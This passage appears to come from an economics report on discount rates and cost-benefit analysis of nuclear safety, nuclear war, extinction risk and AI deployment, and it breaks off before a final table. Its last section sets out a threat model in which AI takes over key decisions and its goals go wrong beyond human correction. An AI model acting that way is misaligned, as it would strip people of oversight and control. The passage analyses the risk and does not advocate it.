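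**PV = R × D × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r**

where D is the expected dose averted each year, R is the value of averting one person-rem, and T is the number of years the plant has left.

In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) valued each person-rem of radiation exposure at $2,000. It multiplied a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $3 million by an estimated health risk of 7 in 10,000 per rem and rounded the result from $2,100. It also tested a value of $4,000, based on a higher VSL from the Environmental Protection Agency and a newer estimate of the cancer risk. The NRC revised its policy on converting radiation exposure to dollars again in February 2022, according to its *Adding It All Up*.

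For example, a measure that averts an expected 4.2 person-rem a year is worth $8,400 a year at $2,000 per person-rem. If the plant has 26 years left, the total benefit is about $218,000 without discounting, $152,000 at 3% and $101,000 at 7%. Lowering the rate from 7% to 3% therefore raises the measure's present value by half, whereas it raises the present value of a loss a century away about 45-fold.

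Analysts add workers' radiation doses, damage to property on and off the site, and the cost of replacing lost electricity. Other harms are harder to price. The guidelines cite studies that found more anxiety, insomnia and alcohol misuse around Fukushima three years after the accident. Analysts following the guidelines should consider such effects, but the guidelines give no standard price for them.

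### The NRC's discount rates

Under the NRC guidelines, analysts should use the discount rates in the latest version of the White House's Circular A-4. The guidelines specify 7% for the main estimate and 3% as a check. For measures with effects more than 100 years ahead, analysts should use only the 3% rate and also list each year's costs and benefits without discounting.

For a choice like the French one, the results with and without discounting could favor different options. At a 3% discount rate, surface storage is cheaper than Cigéo if society keeps maintaining it. Without discounting, even a constant storage cost of €100 million a year would exceed Cigéo's €25.5 billion after 255 years. An official who sees both results still has to decide how much weight to give people living several centuries from now.

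These instructions come from revision 5 of the guidelines, but the 2004 edition appears to still be in force. In August 2024 the NRC said that its staff had finished the revision but the Commission had not yet approved it. Two years later, the web page for the draft, *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Noto, 2017), still described it as a document for comment.

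With the older Circular A-4 back in force, the NRC still uses discount rates of 3% and 7%. According to a reposted NRC document from 2026, a rule for advanced reactors would save $152 million at 7% and $203 million at 3% over 66 years.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

During the 2011 Fukushima accident, operators had difficulty releasing pressure from the containments, the strong structures that surround the reactors. Venting can stop a containment from bursting, but venting after the fuel has melted also releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent would trap much of that material.

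The United States had 31 boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments. The NRC had already ordered their owners to install reliable vents. In *Consideration Of Additional Requirements For Containment Venting Systems* (SECY-12-0157, 2012), NRC staff recommended filtered vents that could withstand a severe accident.

The supporting cost-benefit analysis, the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, gives the following best estimates for all 31 reactors, in millions of 2012 dollars.

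| Item | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 13 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Workers' health | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Property outside the plants | 29 | 20 | 14 |
| Property at the plants | 20 | 12 | 7.1 |
| Replacement electricity | 15 | 10 | 6.2 |
| **Total benefits** | **77** | **52** | **34** |
| **Total costs** | More than 520 | 520 to 670 | 500 to 650 |

On these estimates, the proposal's costs exceed its benefits at every discount rate from zero upwards. Plant owners would have to spend at least $470 million upfront on installation, about six times the undiscounted benefits, and a positive discount rate would only reduce those benefits.

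The accident probability has a much larger effect. The staff assumed that each reactor had a 2-in-100,000 chance of core damage (serious damage to its fuel) in any year, or about one such accident every 1,600 years across the 31 reactors. The benefits rise in proportion to this probability. The next table shows how several changes would affect the $52 million estimate at a 3% discount rate.

| Change to the estimate | Total benefits |
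|---|---|
| None | $52 million |
| Value a person-rem at $4,000 | About $61 million |
| Stop discounting | $77 million |
| Use the staff's 95th-percentile estimate | $170 million |
| Multiply the accident frequency by ten | About $520 million |

If accidents were ten times as frequent, the benefits would reach the bottom of the cost range. At a 7% discount rate, accidents would have to be about 15 times as frequent. Multiplying the harm done by each accident by the same factor would have the same effect, so the damage that analysts leave out also matters.

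Operating experience alone could not rule out a core damage frequency ten times the staff's estimate. The chance of all 31 reactors running for 40 years without core damage would be about 98% at the estimated frequency and still 78% at ten times that frequency. Estimates therefore have to come mainly from models of how equipment and operators fail, and the Fukushima accident had given people reason to question those models.

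Even so, a tenfold increase would not by itself have made filters the best choice. Slides by the NRC staff compare the filtered vent with an unfiltered vent that can withstand a severe accident. The figures are in millions of dollars per plant.

| Option | Cost | Benefit at 2 in 100,000 | Net benefit | Benefit at 2 in 10,000 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent without filter | 2.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 9.4 | +7.4 |
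| Vent with filter | 16.1 | 1.6 | −14.5 | 16.5 | +0.4 |

At the higher core damage frequency, a filtered vent is slightly better than doing nothing, but an unfiltered vent is about $7 million better than a filtered one, because the filter adds $14.1 million in costs and only $7.1 million in benefits. The filter's benefits cover its cost only if the chance of core damage is about 4 in 10,000 a year, roughly 20 times what the staff assumed.

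### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The NRC staff acknowledged that the benefits they could price did not justify the cost. They relied instead on benefits they could not price, such as easier emergency planning and "defense in depth", the principle that safety should not depend on any single barrier. These benefits would have to be worth $630 million for the proposal to pass under the least favourable of the best estimates. The staff described each as highly valuable but did not calculate its dollar value.

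This judgement was reasonable in one respect, because a filter would still help if an accident developed in a way nobody had modelled. Regulators and plant owners abroad also seemed to find filters worthwhile. Of 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States, 13 had working filters and owners had committed to installing them at another 25. But describing an unpriced benefit cannot show that it is worth twelve times as much as the priced benefits, and the staff's approach could support almost any safety measure.

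In March 2013 the Commission's majority rejected the recommendation and ordered improved vents without requiring filters, according to Beyond Nuclear (2014), a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Power Magazine reported that many people saw the decision as a victory for the industry. It also cited estimates that the equipment would cost $30 million or more, about twice the NRC's figure.

The discount rate had little effect on the outcome. A measure's legal category can matter more, because the NRC must maintain "adequate protection" of the public regardless of cost and applies the cost-benefit test only to safety improvements beyond that level. If the Commission had decided that adequate protection required filters, it could have ordered them even though they failed the test.

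### Building early and decommissioning late

The discount rate has a much stronger effect on the cost of nuclear electricity. Analysts usually compare power stations by their levelised cost, which is the constant price per unit of electricity that would just cover all of a plant's costs. The formula is

**Levelised cost = present value of all costs / present value of all electricity**

Here, the "present value of electricity" is the yearly output discounted like money, because sales in later years bring in revenue later.

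A hypothetical reactor takes six years to build, at $1 billion a year. It then produces 8 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year for 60 years, with running costs of $25 per MWh. Dismantling it ten years after it closes costs $1 billion. A hypothetical gas plant costs $1 billion to build, produces the same annual output for 30 years, and has fuel and running costs of $50 per MWh. The table gives costs per MWh, excluding damage from emissions and accidents.

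| Discount rate | Reactor: construction | Reactor: decommissioning | Reactor: total | Gas plant: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17.1 | $1.39 | $43.5 | $54.8 |
| 3% | $29.2 | $0.57 | $54.8 | $56.4 |
| 7% | $63.7 | $0.08 | $88.8 | $60.1 |

A high discount rate makes decommissioning look almost free, but it doubles the reactor's total cost because the owner must pay for construction years before selling most of the electricity. The reactor is cheaper than the gas plant at 3% and much more expensive at 7%. Even if decommissioning cost ten times as much, the reactor would cost about $56 per MWh at a 1% rate, compared with $89.5 at 7%.

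A low discount rate tends to favour nuclear power over gas, even though it gives more weight to decommissioning and waste. It also gives more weight to an accident late in the plant's life. Whether the added weight on accidents outweighs the lower cost of construction at that rate depends on how likely and how damaging an accident would be.

The rate also determines how much money an owner must set aside for decommissioning. To have $1 billion available 70 years after the reactor opens, the owner would need to invest $126 million on opening day if the fund earned 3% a year, but only $8.8 million if it earned 7%. If the owner planned for 7% and the fund earned 3%, it would contain $69 million when the money was needed. Later taxpayers might have to pay most of the cost.

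### Nuclear war

Cost-benefit analysis has made much less progress on nuclear war than on nuclear power, though researchers have studied parts of the problem. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled how a false alarm could lead to a nuclear attack. Other researchers have estimated deaths from the explosions, and from famine if smoke cooled the climate. This work provides estimates of p and L in the present-value formula, but deciding on a policy also requires estimating how it would change them.

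James Scouras argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the risk from nuclear war. For example, reducing the number of weapons might make a war less destructive, but it could also make one more likely if it weakened deterrence. A filter on a reactor vent doesn't raise the same doubt, because it is very unlikely to increase the chance of a meltdown.

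Suppose a war would kill 100 million people. At a VSL of $10 million, the loss would be $1,000 trillion. Suppose also that an arms agreement has a 60% chance of lowering the yearly probability of war by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the probability by 0.002 percentage points, which is worth $20 billion a year. If this benefit continued forever, its present value would be $2 trillion at a 1% discount rate and about $290 billion at 7%. With the odds reversed, the agreement would cause an equal expected loss.

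In this example, people who disagree about the discount rate can still agree on whether to sign, while people who use the same rate may not if they disagree about deterrence. No published study appears to have done a full cost-benefit analysis of a major nuclear weapons policy, including estimates of its effect on the risk of war and a test of the results at different discount rates.

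## Estimates of what it is worth paying to reduce extinction risk

Several researchers have estimated how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk of human extinction or a disaster close to it. Estimates range from a few dollars per year of life saved to more than a tenth of national income. Studies that count all future generations find enormous benefits, but the size of those benefits depends heavily on the discount rate. In studies that count mainly people alive today, the discount rate matters much less than how much risk each dollar removes.

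### First attempts

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to particle-accelerator experiments, which some people feared could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. He put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. If the experiments had a 1-in-10-million chance of causing it each year, the expected loss to compare with the value of the research would be $60 million a year. Discounting would not matter, because the loss would come in the same year as the experiment.

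His $600 trillion is only about $100,000 for each of the roughly 6 billion people then alive. At a VSL of $10 million, the same risk would cost $6 billion a year.

Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) counted future generations as well, without discounting. Matheny supposed that a $20 billion defence system could halve the risk of extinction from an asteroid over a century, from about 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, the system would save 8 billion years of life on average, at a cost of $2.50 per year.

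Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) used a similar method for biological risks, and assumed that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk over a century by 1% of its initial level. That initial risk is very uncertain. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.

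The table shows roughly how discounting changes the cost of saving a year of life. It uses Matheny's population and horizon for both programmes, uses the 2% figure for biological risk, and assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the century.

| Discount rate applied to years of life | Asteroid defence | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.50 | $0.08 |
| 1% | $63,000 | $2,000 |
| 3% | $380,000 | $12,000 |
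| 5% | $1 million | $31,000 |

American health analysts often treat $50,000 per healthy year of life as good value, or a little over $100,000 after adjusting for inflation and growth. By that standard, asteroid defence is extremely good value without discounting, acceptable at 1% and poor value at 3%. Biosecurity passes at all four rates. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture, likewise reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's case for biosecurity remains substantial even after steep discounting. But the biosecurity result depends heavily on the assumed 2% risk. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, each year of life would cost 200 times as much, or about $2.4 million at a 3% rate.

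### A horizon of over a million years

Tseng, Chen and Hwang (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, estimate the value of halving, from 2026 to 2125, every extinction risk that humans cause or partly cause. They give all generations equal weight over the next 1.6 million years and initially do not discount. To choose plausible hazards, they convert experts' published statements into yearly probabilities of about 0.07% to 1.5%.

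Halving the risk would add between 35 and 49 years to humanity's expected future. With a constant hazard M, the gain is approximately

**(1 − e^(−50M)) / M**

which is close to 50 years whenever M is small. As the earlier comparison of spending on extinction risk found, halving the hazard for one year gains about half a year whatever the hazard is, and here the halving lasts a century.

The gain is 296 to 412 billion years of life. Tseng and colleagues value each year at world output per person, about $13,000. They give two conflicting totals, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion. The second is closer to what their inputs imply.

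They wanted to test discount rates of 1%, 2% and 7%, but any rate above 0.0001% produced negative benefits for some hazards. Lowering the risk of extinction can't be harmful if life is worth living, so these results come from how the model is built. It assumes that humanity will certainly end within 1.6 million years and rescales the probabilities to fit. Without the rescaling, ordinary discount rates don't cause this problem. The next table shows results without rescaling for a hazard of 0.1% a year.

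| Discount rate minus growth rate | Value of halving the hazard for a century, in years of world output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 23 |
| 1% | 2.8 |
| 3% | 0.5 |

The value falls about a hundredfold between the first row and the last. Even so, half a year of world output is nearly $60 trillion, so a large programme would still be worth funding at a high discount rate if it halved the risk.

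### Counting mainly people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't rely on the value of future generations when deciding how much to spend on reducing extinction risk. If the loss of those generations outweighed everything else, a government would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. The two argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments do now.

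Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for a catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which is more than half of a world population of under 9 billion, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

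Their proposed package of measures includes better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. It would cost at most $400 billion over a decade, and they assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value it in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
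2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, its present value at a 7% discount rate is $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion even without counting people born later. Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic to assume a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. On those assumptions, the package is worth about $8 trillion.

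The discount rate has little effect because the delay is short. The table below gives the present value, in billions of dollars, to 340 million Americans of lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, at a constant VSL of $10 million.

| When the harm would occur | 1% rate | 3% rate | 7% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 308 | 253 | 173 |
| In 20 years | 279 | 188 | 88 |
| In 100 years | 126 | 18 | 0.4 |

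If the harm would come in 20 years, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% reduces the present value of preventing it by about a third. Misjudging the effect of the spending by a factor of two would change the estimate more.

The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's calculation is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend this figure by appealing to judgement rather than data, asking readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit the available evidence and decide whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Also, about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs they list would go on biological threats, which Ord estimates have only about a 0.3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a decade.

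The argument for the pandemic measures is stronger. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This is slightly more than the measures would cost, and the argument relies on a kind of disaster that has happened.

### Jones's calculation for AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also leaves future generations out of its main calculation. It takes the development of AI as given, whereas Jones's earlier work asked whether to develop AI at all. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread this payment over that time at 5% to 10% of their income each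 year.

Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. Deciding how much to spend requires an assumption about how the risk falls as spending rises. In simplified notation, Jones assumes that

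**p(X) = p₀ × [1 − a + a(1 − k)^X]**

where X is total spending in years of GDP, p₀ is the risk with no spending, a is the share of it that money can remove, and k is the fraction of that removable share that one year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline p₀ is 1%, and both a and k are one half. A year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%.

Spending should continue until another dollar of lost consumption costs as much wellbeing as the lives it saves are worth. Jones supposes that the danger arrives in ten years, when an American who is now 40 will have about 30 years left. After discounting at 1% a year, he values those years at about 120 times one year's consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5% of 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. (He treats GDP and consumption as equal.)

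The next table gives some results from his full model. The last two columns, in years of GDP, are simple arithmetic from his figures.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk remaining | Total cost over ten years | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
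| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those in which the risk was small or spending achieved little. The average rose to 20.7% when the risk could be as high as 10%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was far above current spending. The article put the right amount at 1% of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year.

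However, these shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.6 years of GDP. This spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk, but removing all of it is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. The cost exceeds the benefit in every row of the table.

The cause appears to be mismatched units. The model measures income over ten-year periods but values life in single years of consumption, so lives count for ten times too much relative to spending. No published critique appears to have raised this.

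If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline yields only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is in line with a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

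The formula is also a poor guide to smaller budgets, because Jones bases it on what a whole year's GDP might achieve, whereas governments would presumably start with the cheapest and most effective measures. In his August 2025 slides, Jones says that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. If each American life is valued at $7.5 million, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 25,000, but Jones's formula implies a reduction of only about 1 in 90,000. Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar removes more than 20 times as much risk as in Jones's baseline, although their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war. No plausible disagreement about the discount rate could change the estimates by that much over ten years.

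| Study | Horizon | Whose lives count | Discount rate | Assumed effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner, 2004 | One year | Humanity, at $600 trillion | Hardly matters | Stopping the experiments removes a 1-in-10-million risk | Worth $60 million a year |
| Matheny, 2007 | 1.6 million years | All generations | 0% | $20 billion halves asteroid risk for a century | $2.50 per year of life |
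| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Very long run | All generations | 0%, with discounting as a check | $250 billion cuts biological risk by a hundredth | Compares well with ordinary health spending |
| Tseng and colleagues | 1.6 million years | All generations | 0% | Halves the risk for a century; no cost estimate | 35 to 49 years of world output |
| Shulman and Thornley | 10 years | Americans | 7%, or 3% | $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points | Worth at least $646 billion |
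| Jones | 5 to 20 years | Americans alive today | 1% | A year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75% | Average of 8.1% of GDP a year, probably too high |

### Facing several catastrophes at once

Governments face several dangers at once. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that evaluating large dangers one at a time can give the wrong answer. Removing all of them may not be worth the cost, even if removing each one alone would be.

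Suppose that removing danger i on its own is worth giving up a share w_i of consumption for ever, and that it costs a share τ_i for ever. If η is 2 and the dangers are independent, society should choose the set of dangers to remove that gives the highest value of

**[1 + Σ w_i/(1 − w_i)] × Π(1 − τ_i)**

where Σ adds and Π multiplies over the dangers in the set. The benefits add up, but each payment comes out of what the earlier payments have left.

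For example, suppose there are five dangers, and removing each one is worth 20% of consumption and costs 15%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

| Dangers removed | Overall gain, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3% |
| 2 | +8.4% |
| 3 | +7.5% |
| 4 | +4.4% |
| 5 | −0.2% |

The best choice is to remove two of the five dangers, and removing all five is slightly worse than removing none. As people remove dangers, they can expect a richer future, so further protection adds less wellbeing. Paying for protection also makes them poorer today, so each further payment hurts more.

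The effect is negligible for small projects. If removing each danger were worth 0.2% of consumption and cost 0.15%, society should remove all five. The interaction matters for spending on the scale Jones considers. A government that separately calculated budgets of 8% of GDP each for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could not simply add them up to 24%.

### Is extinction as bad as the sum of all deaths?

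Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are based on small changes in risk, often around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 18,000, so the size of the change is not a serious problem for applying the VSL. Valuing the removal of a 1% risk all at once requires a larger extrapolation. People who have already paid tens of thousands of dollars have less left to pay with, so their willingness to pay would probably rise less than in proportion to the risk removed.

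It is harder to say whether everyone dying together is as bad as the same number of separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that society's willingness to pay may differ from the $7.5 million per life in Jones's calculation, and tests this with asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid killing its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure.

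Chevalier doesn't conclude from low spending that lives are worth less when everyone is at risk. Spending may be low because the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge, or because each country hopes that others will pay. She cites a survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Low spending is therefore better evidence of what governments will do than of what protection is worth. The VSL also leaves out the loss of future generations, which for many people would make extinction worse than the sum of the deaths.

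The economist Danial Lashkari raises a different problem in the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Some outcomes that people call existential catastrophes, such as an extreme concentration of political power, might kill nobody, and a calculation based on deaths would then give them no weight.

In response to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's work, a commenter objects that some charities save a life for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones uses the standard American method for judging American policy and is not ranking every possible use of money. If lives worldwide are counted, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would save 5 million on average, at $80,000 each. That is far less than the $7 million or more per life that American agencies accept,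 but 16 times what the charities need. This is a good argument for giving more to those charities, although they could hardly spend $400 billion at the same cost per life.

### How accurate do the probabilities have to be?

The probabilities are expert guesses about events that have never happened. Lashkari lists reasons to distrust surveys of AI researchers, including how questions are framed. He also quotes critics who think the best-known survey was designed from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley accept that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

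They reply that the estimates only need to exceed some low value, which depends on the other assumptions. Suppose the package removes about 5% of the risk, however large that risk is. On their most cautious figures, the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true risk is below about 1.1% a decade, compared with their estimate of 1.85%. The figures they prefer allow for a much larger error, since the package still passes if the true risk is a twentieth of their estimate.

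Lashkari also suggests that people may dislike not knowing the probabilities and may want a policy that does well under the worst plausible ones. That would usually favour spending more on prevention, as long as the spending works.

### What would the money achieve?

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of spending lowers the risk of extinction, and there is no record of prevented extinctions from which to estimate it. Jones's simulations allow for this uncertainty by letting a year's GDP eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, but they never let spending increase the risk. Another comment on the forum post warns that this could happen, because people who work on AI safety often accuse each other of making the danger worse. The discount rate would then matter less than whether the spending raises or lowers the risk, as with the arms agreement in the last section.

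The cost of reducing the risk is uncertain too. Lashkari notes that most proposals would also affect how AI develops. Their main cost might therefore be slower progress in medicine or industry, which wouldn't appear in a safety budget. Chevalier adds that if the United States accepts costly limits on its own AI development, other countries may take more risks to gain an economic advantage. American spending would then buy less safety than a calculation for the United States alone suggests.

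## Economic models of when to deploy advanced AI

Economists have modelled whether and when to deploy advanced AI, as well as how much to spend on AI safety. In most of these deployment models, AI could make people much richer or help them live longer, but could also kill everyone. The highest chance of extinction worth accepting ranges from about 2% in some models to 97% in another.

### Faster growth against extinction

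Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. In the simpler of the two models in the 2023 working paper, society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of extinction. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption for ever.

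Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g the growth rate and M the extinction hazard. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of Mv, so society should continue until

**v = g / M**

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption, so v starts at 6. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, society should stop when v reaches 10, and how soon that happens depends on η.

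- If η is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- If η is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by just 57%. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.
- If η is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

The discount rate has no effect here because it scales the gain and the loss by the same amount. The yearly hazard does matter. At a hazard of 2%, society should stop using the AI when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society should never turn the AI on, even if η is 1.

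Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year, compared with 1.7% for the average person and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average.

### A single gamble

In the second model, society either accepts a one-time extinction risk p and gets 10% growth for ever, or refuses and gets 2%. The discount rate now matters. Jones discounts wellbeing at a rate R, which is time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate, and sets it at 2%. If η is above 1, total wellbeing, measured in years of today's consumption, is

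**W = [v + 1/(η − 1)] / R − 1 / [(η − 1)(R + (η − 1)g)]**

The first part is the value of living at the highest wellbeing that consumption can ever provide. The second part is the shortfall from that maximum. Faster growth can reduce the shortfall but cannot raise the maximum. With η = 2, the maximum is 350. The shortfall is 25 at 2% growth and about 8 at 10%, so W is 325 without AI and about 342 with it. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × 342 exceeds 325, which requires p to be below 4.9%.

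The table gives the highest acceptable risk in several cases. The first three columns of results are Jones's, and the last applies the same formula at a much lower discount rate.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, R = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 60% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 0.15% |

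If η is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because people who are already rich gain little wellbeing from more goods. A lower discount rate makes the planner still more cautious. Ordinary growth alone would bring later generations close to maximum wellbeing, so they would gain little from AI but lose everything if humanity went extinct. If η is near 1, wellbeing keeps rising with consumption, and a lower discount rate makes the planner accept more risk.

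Jones's August 2025 slides summarise the published article with slightly different figures: 33% for η = 1, 2% or less for η = 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI also halves mortality.

The assumption of 10% growth is generous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones expects AI to speed up growth only gradually, because tasks that machines can't yet do will hold back the rest of the economy. If AI raised growth to 4%, the formula would give cutoffs of 2.5% for η = 2 and 1% for η = 3.

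### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could raise growth so much might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life don't lose their value as people grow richer. Death from cancer and death caused by AI are equally bad for the person who dies, so a planner can trade one risk directly against the other.

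Jones says that the 25% result holds even if the social discount rate is zero. Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* explains that the later model uses two rates, one for each person's own future and one for the wellbeing of later generations. If people discount their own future at 1% a year, a life is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 discounted years, without AI. With AI it is worth 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67. If the risk is p, society gains when (1 − p) × 67 exceeds 50, so it should accept a risk of up to 25%. Every generation gets the same proportional gain and faces the same risk of never existing, so the weight on later generations cancels out.

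However, this assumes that medicine would never halve mortality without AI. If it would do so anyway a century later, AI would lengthen only the lives of people born in the next hundred years, but extinction would still prevent every later generation from existing. The next table shows the result, excluding effects on consumption and on people already alive.

| Social discount rate on wellbeing | Highest acceptable risk, longer lives only with AI | Highest acceptable risk, longer lives a century later anyway |
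|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 22% |
| 1% | 25% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 0.25% |

So the result holds across discount rates only if refusing AI means permanently giving up longer lives. That seems unlikely, since life expectancy rose a great deal before AI existed.

A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so overvalues options that risk it. Jones concedes part of this. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is much worse.

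Houlden also changes the first model so that the economy grows at 2% a year after society turns the AI off. With η close to 1, this shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In another version, a six-month pause for safety work lowers the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%. Houlden assumes that a pause makes AI safer, but whether it does depends on how researchers use the time.

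### Scenarios for losing control

Jones treats the danger as one roll of the dice. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide it into four steps and allow extinction to come later. Each step has its own probability:

1. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives (p₁).
2. It takes over the most important decisions (p₂).
3. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃).
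4. If its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them (p₄).

Disaster happens if AI takes over and either of the last two steps follows, so its probability is

**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

Growiec and Prettner count permanent human disempowerment as doom too. If AI takes over and its goals stay good, they call the result cornucopia. The economy then eventually grows about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. They think growth that fast requires a takeover, because human decision-makers would slow it down. Without a takeover, AI speeds up growth but doesn't make it explosive.

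The table uses three of their illustrative sets of probabilities. The last three columns follow from the tree.

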